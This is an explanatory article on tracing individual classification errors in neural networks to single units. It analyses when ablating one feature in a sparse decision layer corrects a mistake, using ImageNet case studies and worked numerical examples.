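# Tracing Individual Classification Errors to Single Units in Interpretable-by-Design Networks

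## What does it mean to blame one unit for one wrong classification?

An image classifier assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list, such as "hummingbird" or "bedroom". A text classifier does the same with sentences, for instance by labelling online comments as toxic or harmless. Modern classifiers are usually neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic. Training on labelled examples sets the adjustable numbers in this arithmetic, called weights. To repair a classifier's mistake, a person has to find where in the chain it arose. In some cases, switching off a single internal element and changing nothing else corrects the answer. Researchers in interpretability study how neural networks arrive at their outputs, and one of their questions is whether engineers can build networks in which this happens often and a person can also tell what the element stands for.

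### From an input to an answer

A network processes an image in layers, each of which computes new numbers from the previous layer's numbers. The elements that produce these numbers are called units, and the number a unit produces for a given input is its activation. Roughly, the activation is high when the input contains what the unit responds to and near zero otherwise. In convolutional networks, the classic design for images, a unit has an activation at every position in the image, and a later step can average these activations into one number.

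The last layer turns activations into an answer. Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, treat a whole network as two parts: a feature extractor, which computes the activations, and a linear decision layer, which combines them. The decision layer holds one weight for every pair of unit and class. The score of class *c*, its logit, is

$$z_c = b_c + \sum_i w_{c,i}\,a_i$$

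where $a_i$ is the activation of unit *i*, $w_{c,i}$ is the weight that links the unit to the class, and $b_c$ is a constant. The product $w_{c,i}\,a_i$ is the unit's contribution to the class. The class with the highest logit is the answer; a further step converts logits into probabilities but leaves their order alone. In every error, then, the predicted class leads the true class by some positive amount, the margin. ResNet-50, a widely used image network, feeds 2,048 activations into 1,000 logits when it classifies ImageNet, the photo collection behind much of the research on this subject. Its decision layer therefore has about two million weights.

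In nearly all of these studies, an error is a prediction that differs from the dataset's label, and the labels are often wrong. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) re-examined ImageNet's validation images with trained annotators and found that about 12% of the original labels were incorrect. A third of the images show objects from several classes, and 3.8% show no object from any ImageNet class. One photograph labelled "pier" shows a suspension bridge. A network that answers "suspension bridge" is right but is counted as wrong, and a unit whose removal changes the answer to "pier" is not at fault. Mislabelled images are also overrepresented among the errors, since a good classifier disagrees with a wrong label more often than with a correct one. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) estimates that 36% of the labels are wrong in ImageNet-Hard, a benchmark of images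 that classifiers tend to get wrong, or 44% after correcting for wrong labels that its method misses. Mislabelled images therefore affect any count of errors with a single cause.

### What can count as a unit

A unit is any internal element of a network that a person can read and change separately. The simplest kind is a neuron. A learned feature is a combination of neurons that behaves as one element. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues, 2022) takes the 2,048 neurons that feed a network's decision layer and computes, for each class, the combinations along which that class's training images differ most. The logit of the class is then a constant plus one contribution from each combination. A unit can also be a concept score, which is a network's estimate of a named property, such as the colour of a bird's wing. Other units are prototypes, which are stored examples,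 or parts of them, that a network compares with its input, and tree nodes, which are the branching points in a decision tree. Some units are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to two or more unrelated things.

A network's design determines which of these it contains. People train an ordinary network for accuracy and look for explanations afterwards, often with a second program. A network that is interpretable by design needs no second program, because the parts that people inspect are the parts that compute the answer. *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks* (Ji, Sun and colleagues, 2025) sorts such networks into five families, including networks that compute named concepts, networks that compare the input with prototypes, and networks that apply logical rules. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the term more narrowly, for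 networks with a structural constraint such as sparse connections, and treats concept networks separately because people fix the concepts in advance. The wider usage is more convenient for tracing errors, since in both structurally constrained networks and concept networks a person can point to a part that was used in the calculation.

The main attraction of building for interpretability is that an explanation added later may be false. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) warns of "just-so stories" that match a network's behaviour on some of its inputs without reflecting how the network works. It also describes a third approach, mechanistic interpretability, which looks for structure that training has produced in an ordinary network.

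In practice, researchers mix the approaches. Wong and colleagues replaced only the decision layer of an ordinary network with one that uses few units per class. This made the final sum easy to read, but the units that feed it are still ordinary neurons, and people have to work out afterwards what each one responds to. We can therefore calculate exactly how much a neuron in such a network added to a logit, but any description of what it detects is an interpretation that could be wrong.

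### Three claims about one unit

"This neuron caused the mistake" can stand for at least three claims, and they need different evidence.

A contribution claim is the claim that one unit added more to the wrong answer than any other unit did. It can be checked by calculating each unit's contribution difference, which is the amount the unit adds to the predicted class's logit minus the amount it adds to the true class's logit. This difference is a more sensible measure than the contribution to the predicted class alone, because a unit may add just as much to the true class.

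A counterfactual claim is that the answer would have been right without this unit. Ablation tests this by replacing the unit's activation with zero, an average or another fixed value and computing the answer again. The biggest contributor can fail this test, because the remaining units may still add up to the wrong class. Several units can also pass it separately for the same image, in which case none of them is *the* cause. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) formalizes a related idea, the contrastive explanation, which is a set of features that is enough to change the prediction if changed, and that contains no smaller set with the same effect. Blaming one unit for one error also requires that the set have only one member and that the new prediction be the true class, not just any different class.

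A unit misfires when it responds to something that is not in the image. To establish that this happened, someone has to say what the unit normally responds to and then check whether the image contains it, because no calculation on the logits can show this.

In an example from Wong and colleagues' study of ImageNet errors, the contribution and counterfactual claims are true but the misfire claim is false. Their network wrongly classified an image as maracas, the percussion rattles. The unit with the largest contribution difference responded to a pattern that the researchers call "red tips", and setting that unit to zero corrected the answer. The unit did not misfire, because the pattern was in the picture. Annotators who saw the image without either class name matched it to a visualisation of this unit. The fault lay in the decision layer, whose weights made red tips strong evidence for maracas,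 presumably because many maracas in the training photographs had them.

The right fix depends on this distinction. Wong and colleagues suggest adding training pictures of maracas without red tips, which would make the network rely less on the pattern. If the unit had instead detected red tips in a picture without any, adding those pictures would not have addressed the error, and the detector itself would have needed fixing.

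Bird feeders give a second case of a correct detection that leads to a wrong class. Neuhaus and colleagues found a feeder in 15% of ImageNet's training images of hummingbirds and part of one in another 15%. They then collected web photographs of feeders without hummingbirds, and four different ImageNet networks classified them as "hummingbird". Some of these photographs show bees on the feeder, so a correct class was available. The finding shows that a feeder alone can trigger the class, but it does not show whether one unit decided the class of a particular bee photograph. Their proposed correction removes the positive contributions of every combination they marked as misleading for a class, all at once. If a class has several such combinations, a corrected answer does not single out one of them.

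*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) shows a photograph of someone gardening that a classifier labeled "cutting vegetables". The researchers ranked the units by their contribution to the predicted class and looked at where in the picture each one was active. The second-ranked unit, a table detector, had misfired on the ground. This may explain the error, but the ranking leaves out what the same units contributed to "gardening". The researchers also did not switch the table unit off, so we don't know whether the classifier would have avoided the error without it.

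A unit can also affect a prediction without deciding it. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a second network to extract learned features from an aircraft classifier's activations. Suppressing eight selected features one at a time sometimes slightly reduced the evidence for the predicted class, but never changed which class was predicted.

### Single units in ordinary networks, 2017 to 2020

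Interest in single units predates interpretable-by-design networks. Barez and colleagues trace it to Geoffrey Hinton's 1986 work on how a concept can be spread over many units, and then to the mid-2010s, when researchers used visualisations to inspect neurons by hand and found some that tracked edges in images or quotation marks in text.

Network dissection, the method of Zhou, Bau and colleagues, replaced the hand inspection with a score. They assembled images in which people had marked, mostly pixel by pixel, where each of about 1,200 concepts appears. For each unit, they found the activation level that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of positions and treated the regions above that level as its detections. The score for a unit and a concept is the area where the detections and the concept overlap, divided by the area that either covers. A unit counts as a detector for its best-scoring concept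 if the score exceeds 0.04.

"Network Dissection" reports that randomly rotating a layer's activations, which mixes the neurons together without losing information, reduced the number of distinct concepts with a detector by 80%. Single neurons are thus more meaningful than arbitrary mixtures of neurons, so it is reasonable to examine them one by one. Their labels are rough, however. In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image network, 71% of human raters' votes endorsed the automatic labels, compared with 91% for labels that people had written. When a unit labeled "table" responds to the ground, either the unit misfired or "table" is too narrow a name for what it detects.

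A unit's label does not show that the network uses the unit, so researchers tested this by ablation, or removing units. An earlier study by Ari Morcos and colleagues had found that a unit's selectivity for one class is a poor guide to its importance for overall accuracy, which cast doubt on interpreting selective units. In response, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, measured accuracy for each class. They removed a unit that responds to beds from an AlexNet that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of place. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and 15 on bedrooms.

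*Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) extended this to VGG-16, a deeper network that classifies the same 365 kinds of place. Of the 512 units in the layer, the four that mattered most for "ski resort" detected snow, mountains, houses and trees. Without those four, the network's accuracy at telling ski resorts from other places dropped from 81.4% to 64.0%, where guessing gives 50%. Accuracy dropped to 53.5% without the twenty most important units, and was 77.7% when only those twenty were kept.

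This is good evidence that the network relies heavily on small groups of readable units to recognize a class, but it doesn't establish the cause of any one error. The experiments count the correct answers lost when units are removed. Blaming a unit for an error requires showing that removing it makes the answer correct. The experiments also report only net changes. With 200 test images per class, a fall of 23 points means a net loss of 46 correctly classified youth hostels, and the same ablation may have corrected a few that were previously misclassified. Zhou, Sun and colleagues noticed that some classes gain slightly when a unit is removed, but they judged the gains not meaningful and left out the details, where corrected errors would have shown up.

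Leavitt and Morcos point out in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) that ablation removes a unit from a network that was trained with it, so it cannot show how the network would have developed without that unit. They also cite the "sentiment neuron", a well-known unit in a text network that tracks whether a review is positive or negative. When other researchers ablated it, the network could still detect sentiment almost as well as before.

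Bau and colleagues come closest to examining a single error in their analysis of an adversarial attack, a tiny deliberate change to an image that makes a network fail. The attack made the network classify a photograph of a ski resort as a bedroom. Activation fell in the units that detect snow, mountains, houses and trees, and rose in those that detect beds, heads and sofas, at places where the picture has none of these things. The misfiring units are easy to identify, but several misfire at once, while others respond too weakly to what is there. Testing whether restoring any one of these units would bring back "ski resort" would require a separate experiment.

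## When does switching off one unit correct an error?

When a unit feeds directly into a linear decision layer, a person can work out by subtraction whether switching it off would correct an error. Call the predicted class *p* and the true class *l*. Each logit is a constant plus a sum of contributions, so the margin between the two classes has the same form:

$$m = z_p - z_l = (b_p - b_l) + \sum_i d_i, \qquad d_i = (w_{p,i} - w_{l,i})\,a_i$$

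The term $d_i$ is the contribution difference of unit *i*, by which Wong and colleagues rank the units behind an error. Setting unit *j* to zero deletes its term and leaves every other term alone, so the new margin is $m - d_j$. The true class overtakes the predicted class exactly when

$$d_j > m$$

When a unit is switched off, the new margin is the sum of the remaining contributions, including constants. Switching off the unit therefore corrects the error only if that sum favours the true class. Otherwise, the error remains even if the unit was the largest contributor to it.

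Switching off a unit can correct an error even if the unit lowers the predicted class's logit. For example, a unit with an activation of 2, a weight of −0.1 for the predicted class and a weight of −0.9 for the true class lowers the predicted class's logit by 0.2 and the true class's logit by 1.8. Its contribution difference is 1.6, so if there are only two classes, switching it off corrects any error with a margin smaller than 1.6.

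The subtraction is exact because nothing follows the unit except a sum. If researchers ablate a unit in an earlier layer, later units receive different inputs and may make up for the loss, which is known as compensation. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the later units responsible for compensation in language models were already working against the ablated unit before the ablation. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, state that if no later component depends on a unit's output, ablating the unit changes the logit by exactly as much as its direct contribution changes. They also note an exception, which is that many language models end with a normalisation step that divides all activations by a common positive factor, and ablating a unit changes that factor. This changes the size of the logits but, if the classes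 have equal constants, cannot change their order. ResNet-50 has no such step between its last activations and its decision layer.

### When the answer changes but stays wrong

For a classifier with two classes, such as one that labels comments toxic or harmless, the condition $d_j > m$ settles the matter. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, and switching off a unit changes the logit of every class for which the unit has a nonzero weight. The true class has to beat all of them:

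$$(w_{c,j} - w_{l,j})\,a_j > z_c - z_l \quad \text{for every class } c \neq l$$

For the predicted class, this condition is the same as before. For a class that already trails the true class, the right-hand side is negative, so the condition fails only if the unit supports the true class much more strongly than it supports that class.

Neuhaus and colleagues describe a kind of error where this matters. Fireboats and fountains both appear with water jets, but more of the training photographs with jets show fireboats, so a classifier can learn to treat a jet as a sign of a fireboat and misclassify fountains. Suppose a photograph of a fountain receives these logits, invented for illustration.

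| | Fireboat (predicted) | Fountain (true) | Lakeside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original logit | 5.0 | 4.0 | 3.8 |
| Contribution of the water-jet unit | 2.5 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Logit with the unit switched off | 2.5 | 3.0 | 3.6 |
| Logit without the unit's contribution to "fireboat" only | 2.5 | 4.0 | 3.8 |

The water-jet unit contributes 1.5 more to "fireboat" than to "fountain", and the margin between them is 1.0, so switching the unit off puts "fountain" ahead of "fireboat". But the unit also supported "fountain", and without it the network predicts "lakeside".

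Removing only the unit's contribution to "fireboat" gives the right answer. SpuFix, the correction that Neuhaus and colleagues propose for misleading features, works this way and leaves the logits of the other classes unchanged. But it can't reorder those classes, so if "lakeside" had started ahead of "fountain", it would have stayed ahead. A success with this method also supports a narrower claim than a successful ablation does, because it concerns only the feature's link to one class rather than everything the feature contributes.

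When a third class is involved, a lower-ranked unit can also correct an error that the top-ranked unit does not. With only two classes, the unit with the largest contribution difference passes the test if any unit does. But suppose the fountain example also includes a unit that contributes 1.2 to "fireboat" and nothing to the other two classes. Its difference is smaller than the water-jet unit's, yet switching it off leaves "fountain" with the highest score, 4.0 against 3.8 for each of the others. Wong and colleagues switched off only the top-ranked unit for each error, so their procedure can miss errors that a lower-ranked unit would have corrected.

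Probabilities depend on the other classes in a similar way. Ju, Park and Lee (2023), in *NeuroInspect*, a method for debugging image classifiers, derive how zeroing a unit changes the probability of a class. For the true class, their result amounts to

$$\frac{P_l}{P'_l} = \frac{1}{\sum_c P'_c\, e^{(w_{c,j} - w_{l,j})\,a_j}}$$

where $P$ is a probability before the removal and $P'$ the probability after it. If a unit has the same weight for every class, all the exponents are zero and the ratio is 1. Such a unit may be strongly active and add a great deal to the predicted class's logit, but switching it off changes no probability at all.

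Removing parts of an image instead of units can also change the answer to a third class. Vermeire and Martens (2020), in *Explainable Image Classification with Evidence Counterfactual*, divide a photograph into segments and blank out or blur segments until the classifier's answer changes. In a photograph that the classifier labelled "military uniform", blurring the name tag, medal ribbons, bow tie and neck changed the answer to "mask". When they searched instead for a removal that leads to "suit", they found the name tag, ribbons and buttons, with the neck left in place. Which segments count as the deciding evidence therefore depends on the target class, and correcting an error requires that target to be the true class.

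Vermeire and Martens ran this targeted search on 2,121 misclassified ImageNet photographs. Within 15 seconds per image, it found a removal that led to the correct class in 86% of cases. This result is weak evidence about single causes, because the search could remove as many segments as it needed and a single segment can affect many units. In all but one of the 290 failures, the search still narrowed the gap between the true class and the predicted class, so a removal can weaken an error without correcting it.

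### Three images with the same margin

The next three images are also invented. Each has a margin of 1.00, equal constants for the two classes, and no third class close enough to matter.

| Image | Contribution differences | Margin after switching off each unit in turn |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.80, 0.20, 0.10, −0.60, −0.50 | −0.80, 0.80, 0.90, 1.60, 1.50 |
| B | 1.40, 1.30, −1.70 | −0.40, −0.30, 2.70 |
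| C | 0.40, 0.30, 0.30, 0 (silent) | 0.60, 0.70, 0.70, 1.00 |

Image A is a clear case of a single responsible unit, because switching off the 1.80 unit corrects the error and switching off any other unit does not. Switching off the 0.20 and 0.10 units together still leaves the wrong class ahead by 0.70, so any set of units whose removal corrects the error must include the 1.80 unit.

Image B looks similar if only the top-ranked unit is tested. The 1.40 unit passes, so a researcher might report it as the cause, but the 1.30 unit passes too. Removing the 1.40 unit leaves differences of 1.30 and −1.70, and removing the 1.30 unit leaves 1.40 and −1.70. Both sums favour the true class. The error needed both units, so removing either one corrects it. A successful ablation of one unit therefore doesn't show whether ablating another would also have worked. This is easy to check with two classes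 in contention, because exactly one unit passes if the largest difference exceeds the margin and the second largest does not.

More units tend to pass the test when the margin is small. If *k* units each have a difference above *m*, their sum is more than *km*, so everything else has to favour the true class by more than (*k* − 1)*m*. In image B the third unit supplies this opposing evidence. Two passing units require opposing evidence of more than 1.00 when the margin is 1.00, but only a little more than 0.01 when the margin is 0.01. In a near-tie, many units may therefore pass although none of them matters much, and a report that one unit "caused" the error means less than it would for image A. It would help if studies gave the margin alongside the result.

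The opposite situation, a large lead and small contributions, is also common. In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, suppressing a learned feature in only part of the image reduced the classification margin by 0.007 on average. Suppressing it everywhere reduced the margin by 0.113, while suppressing random features had almost no effect. No prediction changed, so every lead must have been larger than the amount the suppression removed. When each unit contributes little compared with the margin, correcting an error would take several removals at once, if removals can correct it at all.

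### Errors of missing evidence

Switching off units cannot correct the error on image C. Its three active units favour the wrong class only weakly, and a fourth unit, which should have contributed −2.00, is already silent, so switching it off changes nothing. Switching off the largest active unit leaves a margin of 0.60 in favour of the wrong class, and switching off all three leaves a tie. Raising the silent unit to its proper level changes the margin to −1.00 and corrects the error, as does raising it to anything above half that level.

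Images A and B are misclassified because of false evidence, meaning that something active in the network supports the wrong class too strongly. Image C is misclassified because of missing evidence, as the true class lacks support it should have had. Removals can at best delete every positive difference, which leaves the constants and the active evidence for the true class. If these together do not favour the true class, no set of removals will correct the error. *Counterfactual Explanation Algorithms for Behavioral and Textual Data* (2019) has this limit in its definition of a counterfactual explanation, which is the smallest set of active features whose zeroing changes the predicted class. A word missing from a document can never appear in such an explanation, even if its absence caused the error.

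Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, produced both kinds of error with a single misleading pattern. They trained a network on photographs of skin lesions in which every benign lesion had a colourful patch beside it and no malignant lesion did. When they reversed the arrangement, the network recognised 0% of the malignant lesions with a patch and 4% of the benign lesions without one. The errors on malignant lesions come from false evidence, so removing the network's response to the patch might correct them. The benign photographs have no patch, so there is no response to remove. The experiment did not test whether one unit carried the patch signal, but if one did, switching it off might still correct the errors on malignant lesions and not those on benign ones.

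The patch-detecting unit is correctly inactive in those benign photographs, since they contain no patch. The fault is that the network relies on it too heavily. Neuhaus and colleagues cite an older example of the same problem, in which classifiers fail to recognise a cow on a beach because the usual grass is missing. Ju and colleagues reproduced the effect deliberately by training animal classifiers on data in which all images of one class shared an extra element, such as a chair in every picture of a dog. On images of the class without that element, accuracy was between 39% and 68%. They then retrained only the decision layer, on the same images, so that it relied less on the neurons tied to the extra element, and accuracy rose by 3 to 23 percentage points. When a unit is correctly inactive, the weights need changing, as they did for the maracas.

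In other errors, the relevant object is in plain view, but the network extracts too little evidence from it. Vermeire and Martens removed every segment of a photograph except those showing a computer mouse, and the classifier still did not predict "mouse". This suggests that competing objects were not the whole problem, although the classifier may have failed only because a nearly blank picture is unlike anything in the training data.

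*Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) measured missing evidence in a language model, which in effect chooses among classes when it picks each next word. It examined 33 errors in which the model wrote "is" when it should have presented something as possible. Only 43.5% of the 2,302 learned features specific to expressing possibility were active, at about two-thirds of their usual strength. Features specific to necessity made up 18.5% of the total activation, compared with 5.3% in typical expressions of possibility. The errors involved both missing and false evidence, and the shortfall extended over more than a thousand features, so no single silent unit is likely to account for them.

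Whether an error counts as false or missing evidence can depend on the layer examined. Hesse and colleagues show that some units are active partly because something is absent. In the last layer of ResNet-50 before the decision layer, they took the 100 images that activate each unit most and pasted a small patch into a corner. Average activation was 0.18 without a patch, 0.16 with a random patch and 0.03 with a patch chosen because it suppresses the unit. Several of these units responded to features of one dog breed and were suppressed by features of a similar breed. If a spaniel's snout were hidden, for example, a spaniel-snout detector would be inactive and could not suppress a setter unit in the next layer, so the network might output "Irish setter". Ablating the setter unit would then show that it supplied false evidence, but in the layer before it, the same error would count as missing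 evidence because the snout was not detected.

A search for causes can cover both kinds by raising activations as well as lowering them. Ju and colleagues do this by adding an adjustable number to each activation that feeds the decision layer. They optimise these numbers to move the network towards the true class, with a penalty that keeps the changes few and small. The sign of each number shows whether the feature was too active (negative) or not active enough (positive). For image C, such a search could find the silent unit.

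Raising a unit is weaker evidence than switching one off, however. With two classes in contention, any unit whose weight is larger for the true class than for the predicted class will correct the error if its activation rises by more than

$$\frac{m}{w_{l,j} - w_{p,j}}$$

Almost every error can be corrected by increasing the activation of some unit, so the success of an increase is very weak evidence that the unit caused the error. Setting a unit to zero avoids this problem because the researcher cannot adjust the value until the network gives the right answer. To attribute an error to a silent unit, a researcher needs an independent reason for the activation it should have had, such as its usual activation on correctly classified images of the true class, or a person's judgement that the feature it detects is in the image.

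## How many ImageNet errors could be corrected by switching off one feature?

The maracas photograph comes from a systematic count in which Wong and colleagues zeroed the top-ranked unit for every ImageNet photograph their network misclassified. In the main text, they report that this corrected over 30% of the errors, but in an appendix they give 26%. Both figures are for a modified ResNet-50, whose decision layer they had replaced with a sparse one, in which most weights are exactly zero.

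### Fitting a sparse decision layer

They left the trained feature extractor as it was and passed the training images through it. They then fitted a new decision layer to the resulting activations with the elastic net, a statistical method that puts a price on every weight. It looks for the weights that minimise

$$L(w) + \lambda\left(\alpha\sum_{c,i} |w_{c,i}| + \frac{1-\alpha}{2}\sum_{c,i} w_{c,i}^2\right)$$

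where $L$ measures how badly the layer predicts the training labels, $\lambda$ sets the price, and $\alpha$ divides it between the two sums. The absolute values produce the zeros. Cutting a weight from 0.02 to 0.01 saves as much as cutting it from 1.02 to 1.01, so a weight that helps the predictions by less than its price shrinks until it disappears. The squares cost almost nothing when a weight is tiny, so they rarely remove one, but they tend to bring correlated units into the layer together.

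The solver starts with a penalty on nonzero weights so high that every weight is zero, then lowers it in steps, producing a series of layers from empty to dense. Existing software was too slow for ImageNet, so Wong and colleagues wrote their own, which computes the series in about six hours. They then picked the sparsest layer whose accuracy on held-out images was within 5% of the best.

They did this for a standard ResNet-50 and an adversarially trained one. In adversarial training, researchers slightly alter the training images to fool the network. This lowers accuracy on ordinary photographs but tends to produce units that people find easier to interpret. For both networks, they also measured accuracy using only the ten features with the largest weights, and then using only the rest.

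| Network | Decision layer | Accuracy, all features | Top ten only | All but the top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Dense | 74.0% | 58.5% | 55.2% |
| Standard | Sparse | 72.2% | 69.8% | 10.8% |
| Adversarially trained | Dense | 61.2% | 29.0% | 34.7% |
| Adversarially trained | Sparse | 60.0% | 45.8% | 19.8% |

Sparsity lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points in either network. The standard network's dense layer still classifies 55.2% of images correctly without its top ten features, so other features duplicate much of their evidence. The sparse layer has little of this duplication. In the adversarially trained network, which produced the 26% figure, the sparse layer's top ten features alone give an accuracy 14 points below that of the full layer, so the smaller weights also matter.

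The difference between dense and sparse layers was larger for text. With a dense layer, a sentiment classifier restricted to its top five features was right 53.1% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. With a sparse layer, it was right 90.4% of the time, whether it used its top five features or all of them. A sparse classifier for severely toxic comments was an exception, scoring 67.6% with all its features and exactly 50% with its top five.

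The elastic net fit also makes single-unit errors more likely. Suppose two neurons carry the same misleading signal and each contributes 0.7 to the wrong class's margin of 1.0. Switching off either one leaves the wrong class ahead by 0.3. If the elastic net drops one neuron and gives the other the full 1.4, switching that one off corrects the error, even though the feature extractor and the misleading signal haven't changed. A high rate of single-unit errors is therefore partly a product of how the layer was built. Building it this way makes errors easier to trace, but the rate is weak evidence of how the original network fails.

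### Two counts of correctable errors

The appendix gives more detail on the count, which used the adversarially trained ResNet-50 with a sparse layer that reaches 57.65% accuracy and uses 39.18 features per class on average. This layer is less accurate than the one in the table, so it is probably a different fit. Zeroing the top-ranked feature corrected 5,673 errors. An accuracy of 57.65% on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images means about 21,200 errors. The corrected errors are nearly 27% of that total, so the published numbers roughly agree.

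The main text gives its figure of over 30% for "the sparse decision layer" without naming the network, which may be the standard ResNet-50 or another fit of the adversarially trained one. The two figures should be kept separate, because averaging them or treating one as a correction of the other would assume that they describe the same layer.

Either way, most errors remained. In the appendix's count, about 15,500 images were still misclassified after the researchers switched off the feature that most favored the wrong class over the true one. These errors could have had several causes acting together, too little evidence for the true class, or a third class that took the lead. Switching off a lower-ranked feature might have corrected some of them, so the 26% is a minimum for the share of errors that some single feature could correct. It is not a minimum for the share with only one such feature,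 because switching off a second feature instead might also have worked. The paper gives no margins, so we can't tell how many of the 5,673 were near-ties.

Zeroing most features could not have had the same effect, because the layer is sparse. Each class uses about 39 of the 2,048 features, so at most about 78 have a weight for either of two given classes, and only those can change the gap between the two classes' scores. A randomly chosen feature would therefore be irrelevant to a typical error at least 96% of the time.

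A comparison with correct answers would be more informative. If zeroing the top feature also changed a quarter of the correct answers, reliance on one feature would be a general property of the layer and would not explain its errors. Wong and colleagues did not report this comparison. The table suggests that correct answers also depend heavily on a few features, since the standard network's sparse layer loses most of its accuracy without its top ten features, but removing ten features is a much harsher test than removing one.

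The count also depends on knowing the right answer, because computing a contribution difference requires a labeled photograph. Correcting all 5,673 errors would raise accuracy from about 58% to 69%, but only by using the labels to find which answers were wrong. The method is useful for diagnosing errors but can't correct them automatically.

### No rate for the dense layer

The paper doesn't give a comparable rate for the same network's dense layer, although it compares the two kinds of layer in several other ways. The dense layer's rate is probably lower than 26%, because its evidence is spread over more features, but without a measurement we can't say how much of the 26% is due to sparsity.

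The closest evidence is from an experiment on sentences that a classifier had labelled positive. The researchers picked one feature that a positive word activated, then replaced that word with one that pushes the feature in the opposite direction. For example, "A marvel like none you've seen" became "A failure like none you've seen". The label flipped 73.1% of the time with the sparse layer and 52.2% with the dense one. This suggests that single features have more influence in a sparse layer. But replacing a word could change other features too, and the experiment did not concern errors.

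Sparse layers were also easier for people to interpret. In another experiment, annotators saw pictures of five features that the adversarially trained network uses for an unnamed class, then guessed which of three photographs the network would rate most likely to belong to that class. They were right 63.0% of the time for the sparse layer and 35.6% for the dense one, compared with 33.3% for random guessing.

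Some faults that the researchers found through a sparse layer were also in the original network. A comment classifier, which other researchers had retrained to remove bias, treated words for identity groups as evidence against toxicity. Adding "christianity" to toxic comments made the sparse version classify them as harmless in 74.4% of cases, and the original version in 62.2%. A sparse layer can thus reveal a real weakness in the dense layer but exaggerate its size. The same may be true of individual errors, but a feature that decides an error in the sparse layer does not necessarily decide it in the dense layer.

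### What annotators saw in the misclassified images

Removing a feature can correct an error even if the feature is meaningless to people. To test whether people could recognise the blamed features, Wong and colleagues randomly selected 1,330 of the 5,673 correctable errors and showed each image to five paid annotators. Each photograph appeared beside two synthetic pictures, each made to activate one feature strongly. One showed the feature that most favoured the true class. The other showed the blamed feature in about half of the tasks and a randomly chosen feature in the rest. The annotators did not know the true or predicted class. They marked each picture whose pattern matched the photograph and, if they marked both, chose the better match.

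| Feature shown beside the true class's top feature | Matches the image | Better match |
|---|---|---|
| Blamed feature | 70.7% | 60.1% |
| Random feature | 16.6% | 10.6% |

The gap between the rows is large, and knowledge of the class names cannot explain it. In most of these cases, the blamed feature apparently responded to something visible, as it did with the maracas. If the sample is representative, about 18% of the network's errors (70.7% of 26%) could be corrected by switching off the top feature and also involved a pattern that people could see.

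In the other 29% of cases, annotators did not see the blamed pattern. The unit may have misfired in these cases, or the synthetic picture may have been a poor guide to what the unit detects. The instructions may also have raised the numbers, because annotators had to select at least one pattern even if they saw neither. This can't account for the gap between blamed and random features, but it makes 70.7% a less reliable estimate of how often the pattern was present.

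The study also left out the errors that zeroing the top feature did not correct. Annotators might have recognised the top-ranked feature just as often in those images. If so, we could infer from a visible pattern that the network's strongest evidence was real, but not whether that evidence decided the answer. The main text presents the percentages as shares of "misclassified images", which readers could easily take to mean all errors.

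### What "zero" meant

The count depends on what the researchers replaced the activation with. Wong and Santurkar (2021), in *Improving Deep Network Debuggability via Sparse Decision Layers*, released code that standardises each activation before it reaches the sparse layer, by subtracting the feature's average over the training images and dividing by its standard deviation. The solver, *glm_saga* on PyPI, requires this step, according to its documentation. On the standardised scale, zero is the feature's average, so setting the feature to zero would give it its average activation rather than silence it.

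This is the more natural reading of the paper, because its formula multiplies the layer's weights by the feature values, which the paper describes as normalised, but it is still an inference. The scripts for training and for handling features do not include the error count, and a blog post about the study, *Debuggable Deep Networks*, describes setting the feature's "activation" to zero, which could equally mean zero before normalisation.

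The difference between zeroing a feature's standardised value and zeroing its raw activation matters most for missing evidence. Suppose a feature has an average activation of 0.5, a standard deviation of 0.25, a weight of 0.4 for the true class and no weight for the predicted class. If its activation on some image is 0, its standardised value is −2, so it lowers the true class's logit by 0.8. Its contribution difference is +0.8, and it may well rank first. Setting the standardised value to zero raises the raw activation from 0 to 0.5 and shrinks the margin by 0.8. Setting the raw activation to zero would change nothing, because it is already zero.

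Under the standardised reading, some of the 5,673 errors may have come from a feature whose activation was too low, and the "removal" may have corrected them by raising it. The pattern that activates such a feature could be absent from the photograph without any misfire, which might explain some of the 29% of cases where annotators did not see the pattern.

For an overactive feature, the choice affects how much the margin changes. Suppose the same feature has an activation of 1.5 and a weight of 0.3 for the predicted class only. Returning it to its average reduces the margin by 1.2, and silencing it reduces the margin by 1.8. A recount with raw zeros could therefore correct more errors caused by false evidence, but it would correct none caused by a silent feature. The total number of corrected errors might rise or fall.

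### When the label is at fault

Wrong labels could affect a large part of this count. If roughly 12% of the labels are wrong, as Volkov and colleagues found, about 6,000 of the 50,000 validation images are mislabelled, which is more than the 5,673 correctable errors. The overlap between the two groups is unknown, and assuming that they coincide would be unreasonable, but they are too close in size for label errors to be ignored.

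The suspension bridge labelled "pier" involves two of the classes that the adversarially trained network confuses most. It confuses piers and suspension bridges at rates of 16% in one direction and 24% in the other, and the sparse layer uses several of the same features for both. Pairs of classes that share more features tend to be confused more often. Some of this apparent confusion may be right answers to mislabelled photographs, and some of the "corrections" may have made a right answer wrong.

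Photographs with several objects may be more common among the correctable errors than among errors in general, though nobody has shown this for these 5,673. If a picture of a desk and a laptop is labeled only "desk", the network may find strong evidence for both and choose "laptop" by a small margin. Removing one laptop feature could then easily change its answer to "desk".

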